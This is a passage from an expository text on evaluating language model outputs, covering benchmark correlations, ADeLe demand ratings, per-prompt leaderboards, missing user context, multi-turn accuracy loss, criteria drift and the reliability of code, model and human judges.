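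| Source of inputs | Exams, older datasets, items written for the test | The user's own requests and documents |
| Source of the standard | An answer key or scoring rule fixed beforehand | The user's goal, situation and preferences |
| Judge | Usually a program, sometimes a model or human raters | The user, or someone who knows the user's purpose |
| Claim supported | A does better than B on items like these | This output is good enough for this purpose |
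| Comparability | High, if everyone runs the test the same way | Low, because inputs and standards differ |
| Cost | High to build, low to repeat | Little preparation, but someone's time for every output |
| Typical error | Taking the score as a promise about a different task | Accepting a fluent output with a hidden mistake or omission |

### One factor behind many scores

Benchmarks have advantages over a user's own impressions. Anyone can rerun a public test, or run it on a new model within hours of release. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, contrasts this with forming an impression of a model from a few questions, which is neither scalable nor scientific. More surprisingly, scores on very different benchmarks tend to rise together, so a model that does well on science questions will probably also do well on coding, and perhaps on a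 task that nobody has tested yet.

Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, measured how closely benchmarks agree, using a public leaderboard as of 6 July 2026 with 12 benchmarks and 421 model configurations (the same model at two effort settings counts as two). The main analysis used the 96 configurations that had all 12 scores. The rank correlation between two benchmarks, which is 1 when they rank the models identically and 0 when the rankings are unrelated, averaged 0.79. A single weighted sum of the scores captured 79.4% of the variance. Researchers call such a common dimension a general factor. *AGC-Bench* (2026) also found one in creative work, where it accounted for 81.5% of the variance in six domains across 83 models.

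Zhu also tested whether the common dimension predicts results on a benchmark left out of the calculation. Four of the 12 benchmarks were "economic", meaning that they imitate paid professional work or tasks with many steps and tools. For each of these four, Zhu averaged the scores on the other eleven benchmarks into one index and used it to predict scores on the omitted benchmark. Zhu tested the predictions on models not used in the fitting, and the index explained 77% of the variance in their scores. This is good evidence that a buyer can learn something about an untested task from ordinary benchmarks.

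The typical prediction error was still about 0.47 of a standard deviation of the models' scores. That is accurate enough to separate strong models from weak ones, but two models on a shortlist may differ by less than that error. Using several factors instead of one index raised the explained variance only slightly, to about 81%, and the improvement disappeared with some prediction methods.

Much of the agreement between benchmarks reflects progress over time. Release date alone explained about half of the variation in Zhu's leading factor. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between benchmarks. It warns that models released years apart will rank similarly on almost any test, but a buyer normally chooses between models released within months of each other. When Zhu removed the date trend, the leading factor's share of the benchmarks'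 shared variance fell from 74.5% to 59.6%, though the uncertainty interval for this drop included zero. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, reports a steeper decline, from 92% of the variance among models of 2023 and early 2024 to 64% among models released from September 2024. The later group contained only four models, so this decline is weak evidence that the factor is weakening.

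The reason benchmark scores rise together matters for unusual tasks. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes two possibilities. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on everything, so improving it helps even with tasks that nobody had in mind. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate and improve together only because developers work on all of them. A high general score then promises much less for an unusual task, because developers may not have worked on it.

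Epoch AI found a little evidence for the contingent view. Anthropic's Claude models stood out in the largest pattern in the scores after the general factor. They were relatively strong at acting through software and relatively weak at vision and advanced mathematics, which fits what Anthropic was thought to be prioritising. The pattern was only borderline significant. A benchmark of something truly unusual would be a better test, but outsiders don't know what the developers trained their models on.

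Either way, the general factor mainly helps with ranking. Hutchinson and colleagues distinguish whether a model is better than an alternative from whether it is good enough. The best of ten models may still write summaries that the clinician can't use. Zhu's held-out tasks were also benchmarks, so the 77% does not measure how well the index would predict results in people's work.

### ADeLe: matching demands with abilities

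A model's overall benchmark score is the same for every request, so it cannot show which requests the model will get right. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) points out that predictions for single requests need variables that differ between requests. For legal questions, these might include how many cases a system retrieves, how old they are, and whether appeal courts have disagreed.

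ADeLe, short for "annotated demand levels", supplies such variables for text tasks in general. Zhou and colleagues developed it with 15 language models and 16,108 test items from 63 tasks. It works as follows:

1. A language model, GPT-4o, rates how much each item demands on 18 scales, from 0 to 5 or more. Eleven scales cover general capabilities such as logical reasoning, and five cover areas of knowledge. The other two record how unusual the item is and how long it would take a competent person. A separate number records how hard the answer is to guess.
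2. The model under study attempts all the items. For each scale, the researchers plot its success rate against the level of demand, leaving out items that demand more on some other scale.
3. They fit a curve to the points. The model's ability on that scale is the level at which its chance of success is 50%.
4. They train a simple predictor for that model, which turns the ratings of a new item into a probability of success.

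Llama-3.1-405B, for example, had an ability score of 4.3 in natural science. It should answer about half of the items at level 4.3 and more of the easier ones, provided the other demands are low. Its average on the relevant items was 62%. Repeating the hardest ones 500 times would have lowered that average to below 40%, but the ability score would have stayed at 4.3. The main advantage of an ability score over a percentage score is that it doesn't depend on how many hard questions the test includes.

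The method also explains the four reasoning scores. The DeepSeek model's abilities in quantitative, logical and inductive reasoning were 4.5, 4.3 and 4.2. A typical GSM8K problem demands levels of 2, 1 and 0, well below the model's abilities, while the hard olympiad problems demand around 4 and sometimes 5.

Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) report the accuracy of the predictions in a preprint of the same title. They measure it as the chance that the predictor gives a higher probability of success to a randomly chosen item the model got right than to one it got wrong. Guessing scores 0.5, as does predicting the model's average accuracy for every item. The ADeLe predictors averaged 0.84 on items from familiar tasks, 0.81 on new tasks and 0.75 on entirely new benchmarks. A fine-tuned language model that read the questions directly did equally well on familiar tasks but scored 0.79 on new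 ones.

The predictions are useful, but they weaken as the task becomes less familiar, which is when a user most needs them. They also cover only items whose answers a grader can mark right or wrong. GPT-4o would give the request for a patient summary the same ratings whichever clinician typed it, and the predictor would give both clinicians the same probability of success.

### Prompt-to-Leaderboard: a ranking for each request

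Another approach uses people's preferences instead of answer keys. On the website Chatbot Arena, visitors type a request, see answers from two models and vote for the better one. The overall leaderboard averages over all requests. It is little help to someone who needs a model for SQL, a language for querying databases, because only 0.6% of the requests involve SQL. A stable SQL ranking needs 3,000 to 5,000 votes on SQL requests, which would mean collecting around a million votes in total.

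Frick, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt-to-Leaderboard*, trained a language model to produce a ranking for any single request. Given a prompt z, it outputs a score θ(z) for every model on the site. The predicted chance that voters prefer model i to model j is

P(i beats j | z) = σ(θi(z) − θj(z)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

Two models with equal scores each have a 50% chance of winning a comparison, and a model that leads by 1 has about a 73% chance. Model i might lead by 1 on a database query but trail by 0.5 on a horror story, where its chance would be 38%. An ordinary leaderboard uses the same formula but keeps each model's score θ fixed for all prompts.

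Frick and colleagues built the system by replacing the part of a language model that chooses the next word with one that outputs the scores. They then trained the whole model to make the actual votes as probable as possible, using up to 1.5 million votes on 130 models. On votes held back from training, the system improved on the average leaderboard by several times as much as that leaderboard improved on a coin flip.

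They also built a router, which sends each request to the model with the highest predicted score. In January 2025 it reached first place on Chatbot Arena with 1,389 points, while the best individual model available to it had 1,364. On the site's Elo scale, a 25-point lead means winning about 54% of direct comparisons. This gain is modest, though the router's lead was about twice as large in each system's weakest category. A version of the router also beat every individual model in its pool on LiveBench, a set of 1,000 questions with objective answers, so the votes evidently carry some information about correctness.

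However, they are still votes, and *Who Defines "Best"?* (2026) found that visitors often vote on problems where preference is not a reliable guide to the right answer. The French government runs a similar site, and *compar:IA* (2026) cautions that the site's rankings depend on who chooses to take part and what they ask.

The formula leaves out what each clinician wants, as the earlier 60/40 split shows. Suppose model i tends to write about chronic conditions, which the majority want, and model j about drug reactions. If each clinician votes for the more useful summary, the system will learn a 60% chance that i wins, or a lead of ln(0.6 / 0.4) ≈ 0.41. The router will then send every such request to model i, so it has the same 60% ceiling as any other system that receives only the request.

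Frick and colleagues offer a form of personalisation that combines the rankings for all the prompts in one person's history. In their tests on mathematics and on Chinese prompts, 100 to 250 prompts were enough to come close to the ranking for the whole category. This adapts the ranking to what the person tends to ask about, but two clinicians with identical histories would still get the same recommendation. The clinician with the new drug in mind can get a different prediction only if she mentions the drug in her prompt.

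## Stating the goal and context that the request leaves out

Anyone who judges a summary for that clinician also needs to know about the new drug. A colleague who sees only the request "summarise this patient's history" and the resulting page can check the dates and spelling, but has no reason to look for any mention of a rash. An evaluator therefore has to recover the missing context first, and how to do that depends on what the request leaves out.

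### Four kinds of gap

In *Contextualized Evaluations*, Malaviya, Chang and colleagues (2024) sorted 3,580 requests from five datasets for benchmarking language models into categories. They developed the categories and had GPT-4o apply them, and a request could belong to several.

| Kind of request | What is missing | Example | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incomplete | A fact that any useful answer needs | What is the best team in the league? | 18.3% |
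| Ambiguous | Which of several meanings the user intends | What is a transformer? | 1.9% |
| Subjective | The user's opinions or values | Who was the greatest philosopher of the 20th century? | 18.7% |
| Open-ended | Which of many valid answers the user wants | Can you summarize recent work on mRNAs? | 76.2% |

GPT-4o also labelled 27.5% of the requests closed-ended, like a question about the capital of France. This share and the open-ended share add up to more than 100%, so at least 3.6% of the requests received both labels. The two labels look like opposites, so the percentages are best treated as rough.

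Each gap has to be filled differently. Anyone who knows which league the user means can complete the first request, though "best" would still be a matter of opinion. The rest of the conversation often shows whether "transformer" means a neural network or a piece of electrical equipment. Only the user can supply a preference. An open-ended request may need no added context, because several answers would do. But the request for a patient summary is also open-ended, and the two clinicians need different summaries. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro all classified 1,881 of the 3,580 requests (53%) as needing more context.

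### Asking, inferring or assuming

A system that lacks context can assume the most likely purpose and answer at once. The user loses nothing when the guess is right, but in the clinicians' case the system still cannot exceed the 60% ceiling. In *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) consider early guessing a rational result of training that rewards helpfulness and often penalises evasive replies. A guess does less harm if the answer begins by stating it. For example, the second clinician would know to look elsewhere if the page were headed "chronic conditions only".

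Inferring means working out the purpose from available evidence, such as the ward, the user's earlier messages or an open document. This doesn't interrupt the user, but a wrong inference can go unnoticed, and the evidence may be private. Asking is usually more reliable but takes the user's time.

A question is worth asking when the loss it is expected to prevent is greater than the cost of answering it:

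(p₀ − p₁) × L > c

Here p₀ is the chance that the output serves the wrong purpose if the system doesn't ask, p₁ is the chance if it does, L is the user's loss from a wrong output, and c is the burden of answering the question. Among the clinicians, p₀ is 40%. If one in ten ignores the question, p₁ is 4%. Suppose a clinician who gets a wrong summary spends ten minutes searching through the record. The question then saves 3.6 minutes on average and takes perhaps ten seconds to answer. Asking whether she prefers bullet points to paragraphs also takes ten seconds, but it saves at most five on average, even if the system would otherwise guess wrong half the time, because she can correct a wrong guess with a ten-second message.

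Rare needs can also justify a question. If one cook in 100 has coeliac disease and the wrong buns mean a day of illness, asking about diet saves an average of about 14 minutes per cook. L is also larger when the user can't see the mistake, as with the missing rash. The first questions should therefore be about facts whose absence wouldn't show in the output.

Malaviya and colleagues' two requirements for a follow-up question fit this rule: it should be "salient" (important enough to deserve an answer) and "actionable" (the answer will affect the response). If every likely answer leads to the same output, p₀ equals p₁ and the question is wasted. Language models tend to propose such questions. Eight people audited 504 machine-made conversations for *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) and found that the lists of details each task supposedly needed were padded with ones that only confirmed a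 default.

Someone who grades outputs for other people, however, should nearly always ask what the outputs are for. The senior clinicians who grade 300 summaries need to ask their colleagues only once, while a wrong assumption would affect all 300 grades.

### What happens when judges know the context

Malaviya and colleagues also tested how much missing context changes a verdict. They wrote the context as follow-up questions and answers, as though the model had been able to ask before replying. For a person making a first pumpkin pie, the questions cover dietary restrictions, the number of servings and the time available. For a parent who wants to know how long speech therapy will take to work, they cover the diagnosis, the child's age and the frequency of sessions. The experiment went as follows:

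1. For each of the 1,881 requests, one of the three models supplied follow-up questions with sets of possible answers. The researchers kept the questions that all three models considered important, an average of 9.3 per request.
2. GPT-4o picked one answer to each question, so that the answers were consistent with one another.
3. Two competing models responded to the request, either with or without this context.
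4. Judges saw both responses and chose the better one or declared a tie. Three people judged each example in the human part. In the other part, five model judges did so. A model judge is a language model that grades or compares the outputs of other models, and neither competitor served as a judge of its own contest.

In a separate check, 251 people reviewed the questions and answers for 154 of the requests. By majority vote, they rated about 76% of the questions important, and about 90% of the answer sets realistic, 80% diverse and 75% complete.

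In the first of three settings, neither the competing models nor the judges had the context. In the second, only the judges had it, and in the third, both did. In each setting, human judges compared three pairs of models on 100 requests per pair, with three judges per request, for a total of 2,700 ratings. The table gives the percentage of requests won by the first and second model in each pair, and the rest were ties.

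| Models compared | Who had the context | Human judges | Model judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini-1.5-Flash | Nobody | 40.2 to 48.8 | 39.1 to 53.0 |
| | Judges only | 40.9 to 50.5 | 53.7 to 46.0 |
| | Models and judges | 52.8 to 33.0 | 68.1 to 31.8 |
| Claude-3.5-Sonnet and Llama-3.1-405B | Nobody | 58.8 to 37.5 | 47.4 to 47.1 |
| | Judges only | 45.9 to 36.5 | 44.9 to 54.6 |
| | Models and judges | 55.6 to 24.4 | 75.3 to 24.5 |
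| Gemma-2-27B and Jamba-1.5-Large | Nobody | 38.8 to 54.1 | 55.2 to 39.2 |
| | Judges only | 36.7 to 50.0 | 46.7 to 52.9 |
| | Models and judges | 49.4 to 34.5 | 63.9 to 35.9 |

In the first two settings, the competing models saw only the request, so any difference between those settings comes from the judging. When human judges learned the context, GPT-4o's share of wins against Gemini-1.5-Flash rose by less than one percentage point. It rose by another 12 points when the models had the context too. The reversal among human judges therefore seems to come from the responses, with GPT-4o making better use of the context than Gemini-1.5-Flash.

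Giving the context only to the judges, with the responses unchanged, reversed the model judges' preference. GPT-4o's share rose by about 15 points in that condition, and by about 14 more when the competing models had the context too. Roughly half of the swing therefore came from a change in how the responses were judged. In the other two pairs, giving the context only to the judges also reversed the model judges' preference, but not the human judges' preference.

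Malaviya and colleagues suggest that model judges explicitly check whether a response meets each stated need, which magnifies small differences, while people call a tie when both responses are adequate. With context, the model judges' tie rate on the first pair fell from 7.9% to 0.3%. The judges may have noticed failures that people overlooked, or given weight to trivial ones. The experiment can't show which, because nobody knows what the people who typed the requests wanted. If a team adds context and relies only on model judges, part of any change in ranking may come from the judges rather than the competing models.

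The human reversal also rests on few cases. Judging by the percentages, GPT-4o won 33 requests without context and Gemini-1.5-Flash won 40. Chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven nearly half the time. When everyone had the context, GPT-4o won 48 to 30, and chance would produce a split at least that uneven about one time in twenty. So people showed a moderately reliable preference only when everyone had the context. All six models date from 2024, so their rankings are now only of historical interest.

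Context also made the judges agree more often. Agreement here is the share of verdicts that match the majority for the same request, which is 100% when all three people agree and 67% when two do. For GPT-4o and Gemini-1.5-Flash, human agreement rose from 70.7% to 75.0% with context for the judges and to 76.0% with context for everyone. The only statistically significant rise among people was for Claude and Llama, from 66.0% to 74.7%. Agreement among model judges rose by 2.7 to 10.9 points, and all of these rises were significant. When one response met more of the stated needs than the other, human agreement was between 77% and 83%. Judges with context were also 5 to 7 points less likely to justify their choice by style, tone or length.

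### Whom a default answer suits

Malaviya and colleagues used the same material to find out which users GPT-4o serves best when it has no information about them. Gemini-1.5-Pro rated how relevant GPT-4o's default answers were to different kinds of user, on a scale from 1 to 5. The ratings were higher for people with a basic understanding of the topic than for experts. They were also higher for users from Western cultures, people with middle to high incomes, and young and middle-aged adults.

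People checked these ratings by rating answers to 75 requests, 25 for each of three attributes. Their ratings correlated with Gemini's at 0.65 for age, 0.53 for culture and 0.28 for economic circumstances. The finding about income therefore depends heavily on what one model rated as relevant to poorer people. Malaviya and colleagues say that firmer conclusions need stronger correlations.

Even when GPT-4o was given the relevant user attribute, its ratings varied considerably with that attribute's value, especially for length, level of detail, gender and age group. An evaluator who has stated the context still has to check whether the output reflects it.

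A more basic limit of synthetic context is that the 251 reviewers could judge whether someone might plausibly want a vegan pumpkin pie, but not how many of the people who ask for help with pumpkin pie want a vegan one. The study also did not vary the number of follow-up questions, so it doesn't show how much context a judge needs. Simulated users can also write differently from real ones. In *Lost in Simulation* (2026), they used politeness markers such as "please" in 39.2% of their messages, compared with 19.9% for human users, and asked questions about twice as often.

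Inventing contexts is an easy way to check whether a verdict would change with the user's situation. If a few plausible contexts reverse it, the original comparison was not a good basis for a choice. The same applies to tests that a team rewrites for an imagined user. To learn which context is common among its own users, the team has to ask them or look at what they do.

### When the context arrives over several messages

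People often supply the missing information themselves, one message at a time. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) tested whether models can combine information given this way. They split 600 complete instructions from existing benchmarks into parts. In one, a boy called Jay is preparing for a snowball fight, and the first part asks how long he needs. Later parts reveal that he makes 20 snowballs an hour, that he wants 60, and that two melt every 15 minutes. A model that answers before it receives the melting rate will calculate three hours. The correct answer is five, because eight snowballs melt each hour, so he gains only 12 an hour.

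In one experiment, a language model played the user and revealed at most one part of an instruction per message. Fifteen models attempted six kinds of task, including programming, database queries, mathematics and summaries, with ten runs of each instruction. On average, they scored 39% lower than when they received the complete instruction at once. When the same parts arrived together as a bulleted list, the models kept 95.1% of their performance with the complete instruction, so rewording the instruction explains little of the loss.

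Most of the loss came from inconsistency. The score in a model's best runs (the 90th percentile) fell by 16%, while the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles more than doubled. Laban and colleagues found that models offered complete answers too early, filled the gaps with assumptions, and then relied on those answers after the user had supplied the missing facts. In a smaller test with two models, splitting the instruction across just two messages caused the problem. Translation was an exception because models could translate each new sentence without revising the earlier ones.

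Repeating earlier instructions recovered only part of the lost performance. On four of the tasks, GPT-4o scored 93.0 with the complete instruction and 59.1 when it was spread over the conversation. Repeating all the earlier parts in every message raised the score to 65.3, and restating everything at the end raised it to 76.6. Laban and colleagues advise users to have the model consolidate everything they have told it, then start a new conversation with the result. An evaluator can judge the final reply against the same consolidated request instead of the last message alone.

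Newer models still show the loss, though it is smaller. The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy* reports that when Laban's team retested models from GPT-5 onward, the drop had shrunk from 39% to 33%, and some models lost only 10% to 20% on Python tasks. Li, Li and colleagues (2026) reran the six tasks in *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, published in September. GPT-5.6 Luna lost 13.7 percentage points, Grok 4.5 lost 16.4 and GPT-4o lost 19.3. GPT-4o had lost about 28 points in Laban and colleagues' 2025 runs, so the test settings affect the size of the loss a good deal, and comparisons are safest within a single study.

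The size of the loss also depends on the application and on the baseline. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (Handa and Azad, 2026) tested ten models, including GPT-5.6 Luna, on answering questions with the help of retrieved documents. Answer quality fell by 11.7% on average when the question emerged over several messages and the system searched with all of them. Some of this loss occurred because the conversational wording made the searches worse. In *SCB* (2026), a test of spoken conversation, GPT-4o Realtime scored 76.6% when the information was spread over several turns. This was lower than its 81.6% with all the parts in one turn, but higher than its 70.0% on the original question.

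Researchers disagree about whether better models will solve the problem. Liu and colleagues argue that they can't, because information that users omit is absent from the conversation, and a larger model only becomes better at guessing what the average user means. This is convincing for the early messages, but missing information cannot explain the performance loss that remains at the last message. By then the user has revealed everything, and the same models do well when they get it all in one list.

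Two remedies suggest that much of the lost performance can be recovered. Liu and colleagues had a second model rewrite the conversation as one complete request, using rules drawn from earlier failures. This raised GPT-5.2's average on four tasks from 48.5 to 72.6. With complete instructions, its average was 92.7 according to the paper, although the four scores listed there average 91.1. Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026), in *Found in Conversation*, trained five small open models to wait or ask when information was missing, then answer as they would if they had received everything in one message. On mathematics, the models reached 92% to 100% of their single-message performance. Training therefore seems able to reduce early guessing, at least in small models on problems with one right answer.

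Laban and colleagues think real conversations probably go worse than their simulations, since real users misunderstand things and give up. In the human conversations analysed in *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* (2026), however, users gave 56% of the task in their first message, and a third of their messages only repeated what they had already said. Both habits might reduce the loss, but its size in ordinary use remains uncertain.

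### Context specification in an organisation

An organisation has to decide whether to adopt a system before most of its users have typed anything. Holmes, Lacerda and Schwartz (2026), in *Making AI Evaluation Deployment-Relevant Through Context Specification*, describe how it can establish beforehand what an evaluation should look for. Their example is a publicly owned rail operator with 1,000 employees that wants help with hiring controllers in 20 regions. An outside supplier's tool would rank the applicants, and a chatbot would answer the human resources (HR) staff's questions about them. The operator is hypothetical, so the example illustrates the method and does not test it. The process has five main parts:

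1. **Inputs.** The team collects what is already known about the setting. For the rail operator, this includes the organisation chart, hiring policies, the supplier's documents, legal obligations, and emails about why managers want an evaluation.
2. **Elicitation.** Through interviews, workshops, surveys or trial runs, the team finds out what matters to the people who will choose the tool, use it or be affected by it. One concern is whether the tool saves staff time or creates rework. Another is whether employees are relying on it too much and losing skills.
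3. **Constructs.** The team turns each concern into a construct, an explicit definition of a property, behaviour or outcome that the evaluation should capture. The two concerns become "productivity" and "over-reliance". The example also includes accountability, because the tool might shift liability to frontline workers, and fairness.
4. **Indicators.** For each construct, the team names things that somebody could observe. For over-reliance, these might include how often HR staff override the ranking, in which direction, and whether they read the chatbot's summary before the application itself.
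5. **Context brief.** A short document records the people involved, the points where they make decisions, the constraints, the constructs with their indicators, and what remains uncertain.

The brief sensibly does not set final metrics, since people's criteria often change once they start grading. It also describes how the system's behaviour might lead to an outcome. Screeners who are short of time may accept the highest-ranked applicants by default, and a chatbot summary may determine their first impression of a candidate. A benchmark of ranking accuracy would miss both effects. The brief therefore separates questions that the team can answer on a computer from those that require watching people work. A test on sample applications could show whether the chatbot misstates someone's qualifications, but not whether screeners stop reading after the tenth name.

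Language models can help extract requirements from policies and logs. Holmes and colleagues warn that a team usually learns about informal workarounds, incentives and time pressure only by talking to people. They also note that many organisations lack the necessary skills and that internal documents are often incomplete or out of date.

Even a good indicator needs interpretation. If screeners rarely override the ranking, they may be relying on it too much, or the ranking may be good. The operator could tell these apart by having screeners assess some applications before they see the ranking.

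The choice of people to consult also affects what the brief contains. The example includes applicants among the affected groups early on, and fairness is one of its constructs, but the sample brief lists only HR screeners, the hiring manager and a representative of rail operations as stakeholders. An experienced applicant whose previous employer used a different job title might fall to the bottom of the ranking without any of these stakeholders finding out.

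## Setting criteria and choosing who judges

The rail operator's context brief lists fairness as a concern, but a judge can't grade an output for fairness without first deciding what to look for. A criterion is one stated property that a judge looks for in an output, and a rubric is a list of criteria, often with weights. The clinician with the new drug wants a summary she can prescribe from, so her criteria might be "names every recorded reaction to a drug, with the date" and "gives the current dose of every medicine". Two colleagues could apply these and mostly agree, which would be unlikely if the criterion were "is safe to rely on".

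Criteria for the same request can differ greatly depending on who writes them. In *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs*, Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues (2026) collected criteria from ten experts (dietitians and mathematics teachers), ten people who had used such experts' services, and five language models. For a question about breakfast cereal, one dietitian wanted any recommended cereal to have less than 20% of the daily value for added sugar and at least 10% for fibre and protein. A lay participant wanted to see every ingredient. A criterion from GPT-4o required "a detailed assessment" of added sugars, which leaves the judge to decide what counts as detailed.

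*LLJ Cards* (Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues, 2026) recommends starting with what an output must never do, because people often find unacceptable behaviour easier to describe than good behaviour.

### Criteria drift

Even careful criteria tend to change once people start grading. *Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues, 2024) describes EvalGen, a tool that helps developers write automatic checks, and a study in which nine practitioners each used it for up to 40 minutes. They evaluated outputs from GPT-3.5-Turbo, which had extracted up to three well-known people or things from each of 100 tweets and described each one in a sentence. GPT-4 suggested criteria, which the participants edited, and then wrote several versions of a check for each criterion. Meanwhile, the participants graded outputs thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and EvalGen kept the version of each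 check that best matched their grades.

Five of the nine participants wanted to add criteria when they saw a kind of bad output they had not foreseen. Participants also reinterpreted criteria they already had. Two had a criterion that extracted entities should be proper nouns, and at first they failed any output with an entity that wasn't one. After seeing how much the outputs varied, both wanted to pass outputs in which most entities were proper nouns. Shankar and colleagues call both kinds of change "criteria drift".

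Hashtags caused similar trouble. One participant did not want the model to extract Nike from "#Nike", while another only wanted the hashtag symbol removed. EvalGen gave both the same check, which looked for the symbol and suited only the second. A third participant said, "I think it's hard to know until you see it."

A team therefore has to start grading to find the criteria it needs for grading. Shankar and colleagues doubt that more time would solve this, because a new model or prompt can produce outputs that raise new questions. They studied nine developers in single sessions, mostly on a task the developers had not chosen. This shows that criteria drift easily, but not how long the drift lasts in a team that grades the same kind of output for months.

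### Learning, or fitting the standard to the outputs

The two participants may have been sensible to relax "all" to "most" if they realised that an occasional common noun did no harm. Or they may have got used to a model that often made this mistake. Szymanski and colleagues raise the same doubt and compare the problem to overfitting, in which a model matches its training examples so closely that it does badly on others. Their participants wrote criteria for each request before and after reading three answers to it.

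After reading the answers, all three groups wrote criteria that described features of them. For example, after reading an answer that began by calling a product a poor choice, a dietitian added that an answer should say right away whether the product was ideal. The dietitians had written no criteria about visual formatting before reading, but wrote an average of 1.4 each afterwards. Other additions look more like learning. When an answer about weight loss recommended the paleo diet and carb cycling, a dietitian added a criterion that ruled out both. She would presumably have objected to them beforehand if asked.

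The models' later criteria mostly described what was in the answers, and seldom what was missing. If three sample summaries all omit the rash, a model that reads them is unlikely to propose a criterion about drug reactions, and a clinician who reads nothing else may not think of one either. So it makes sense to list the essential facts before looking at any outputs. Szymanski and colleagues recommend that experts write criteria first and that lay users add theirs while trying out the system. They did not test whether this produces more reliable scores.

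Testing criteria on outputs that weren't used to revise them helps distinguish learning from overfitting. Before grading starts, the team sets some outputs aside. It revises its criteria using the rest, then grades the reserved outputs as good or bad for the purpose and applies both the old and new criteria to them. Suppose 20 of 50 reserved outputs are bad. If the old criteria flag 10 of these and the new ones flag 16, without flagging more of the good outputs, the improvement extends beyond the first batch.

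The person who grades the reserved outputs should know the purpose but not have seen the first batch, since someone who has got used to a fault will overlook it. Some of the reserved outputs should also come from a different model, in case the new criteria fit only the first model's outputs.

Graders can become stricter or more lenient even when the written criteria stay the same. *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (2025) measured this by having people rate the same control idea in two waves of grading. If the control's rating rises from 6.0 to 6.5 while the average for new outputs rises from 6.2 to 7.0, about 0.5 of the apparent 0.8 improvement comes from more lenient grading. A single control gives only a rough correction, so a team would do better to mix a dozen old outputs in with the new ones.

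### Measuring automatic checks

Once people have graded a sample, a team can measure how well its automatic checks reproduce their grades. EvalGen uses three measures and counts an output as failed if any check fails it:

coverage C = bad outputs that the checks fail / all bad outputs

false failure rate F = good outputs that the checks fail / all good outputs

alignment = 2 × C × (1 − F) / (C + 1 − F)

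Alignment is the harmonic mean of C and 1 − F, so it is high only if both are high. In one test, GPT-3.5-Turbo wrote descriptions of 100 Amazon products from their details and customer reviews. Two of the researchers graded all of them and found 49 bad, often because the text included criticism from reviews or was too long. EvalGen's four checks covered negative reviews, links, formatting and length. Coverage was 0.73 and the false failure rate was 0.39, which gives these approximate counts:

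| | Bad | Good | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed by the checks | 36 | 20 | 56 |
| Passed by the checks | 13 | 31 | 44 |
| Total | 49 | 51 | 100 |

Alignment was 2 × 0.73 × 0.61 / (0.73 + 0.61), or about 66%. For someone about to use a description that passed, it is more useful to know that 13 of the 44 passing descriptions were bad. Passing the checks reduced the chance that a description was bad from 49% to about 30%. SPADE, an earlier system that chose its criteria without human help, needed nine checks and caught only 49% of the bad descriptions at the same false failure rate.

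An alignment score is hard to interpret without a baseline. Failing outputs by coin toss gives 50% coverage and a 50% false failure rate, so alignment is also 50%. On EvalGen's other test, extracting information from 84 conversations between doctors and patients, alignment was only 48%. Yet the checks were better than a coin toss, because they failed 33% of the bad outputs and only 10% of the good ones. Subtracting the false failure rate from coverage makes this clearer, since the result is zero for any random check. It was 0.23 for the medical task and 0.34 for the product descriptions.

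Alignment also gives both kinds of error the same weight, while a hospital might accept many needless rereadings to avoid missing one severe reaction. One EvalGen participant wanted a separate limit for each criterion because some failures were tolerable and others were not. Long rubrics can also reject many good outputs. If ten independent checks each wrongly fail 5% of good outputs, about 40% of good outputs (1 − 0.95¹⁰) will fail at least one check. A team should therefore drop any criterion if failing it would not change what anyone does.

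### Code, models, experts and users as judges

| Judge | Suited to | Typical errors | How to check the judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Length, format, required or banned words | Applies a rule literally when the wording varies | Read the code and run it on graded outputs |
| Model judge | Meaning, tone, whether a stated fact is present | Ignores a criterion or rewards style | Compare its verdicts with people's grades |
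| Expert | Accuracy, safety, missing facts | Disagrees with other experts, has a different purpose in mind | Have a second expert grade some of the same outputs |
| User | Fit with the user's own purpose, clarity | Misses omissions and errors outside the user's knowledge | Compare the output with its source |

EvalGen's participants wanted code to check counts and formats, partly because they did not trust themselves to judge things like word count. They could also read and correct a short program. Code is worse at judging meaning. SPADE's check for negative reviews searched for phrases such as "disappointed", so it could fail a description containing "you won't be disappointed" and miss a complaint worded differently.

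A model judge can handle such variation, but it may not apply the criterion it receives. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) tested this on 1,000 conversations from HealthBench, a health benchmark. The researchers reversed the meaning of each criterion and left the conversation and answer unchanged, so the verdict should have reversed too. It did for only 16.8% of the answers written by Gemma and 32.2% of those written by LLaMA. Some of the reversed criteria may not have been exact opposites, since a small language model wrote them, but this is unlikely to explain such a large shortfall. Malaviya and colleagues had suggested that model judges check each stated need explicitly, but given these results, a team can't assume that they do.

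Human judges also have weaknesses. In *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), people who graded chatbot answers relied on surface cues such as length and the number of references, and merged separate criteria into a few general impressions. People who gave the same score sometimes gave different reasons for it.

Averaging several people's grades makes them more reliable. If r is the reliability of one rater, on a scale from 0 to 1, the reliability of the mean of k raters is

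kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

*Puda* (2026), a study of personalised AI that protects users' data, had eight people grade outputs on three criteria. A single rater's reliability was between 0.33 and 0.47, depending on the criterion, and the mean of all eight reached 0.80 to 0.88, as the Spearman-Brown formula predicts. With three raters, the lowest reliability would have been about 0.60. Averaging helps when the raters are judging the same thing. If half of them want an output to cover chronic conditions and half want it to cover drug reactions, their average score can be reliable without measuring how well the output meets either group's needs.

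### Validating a model judge

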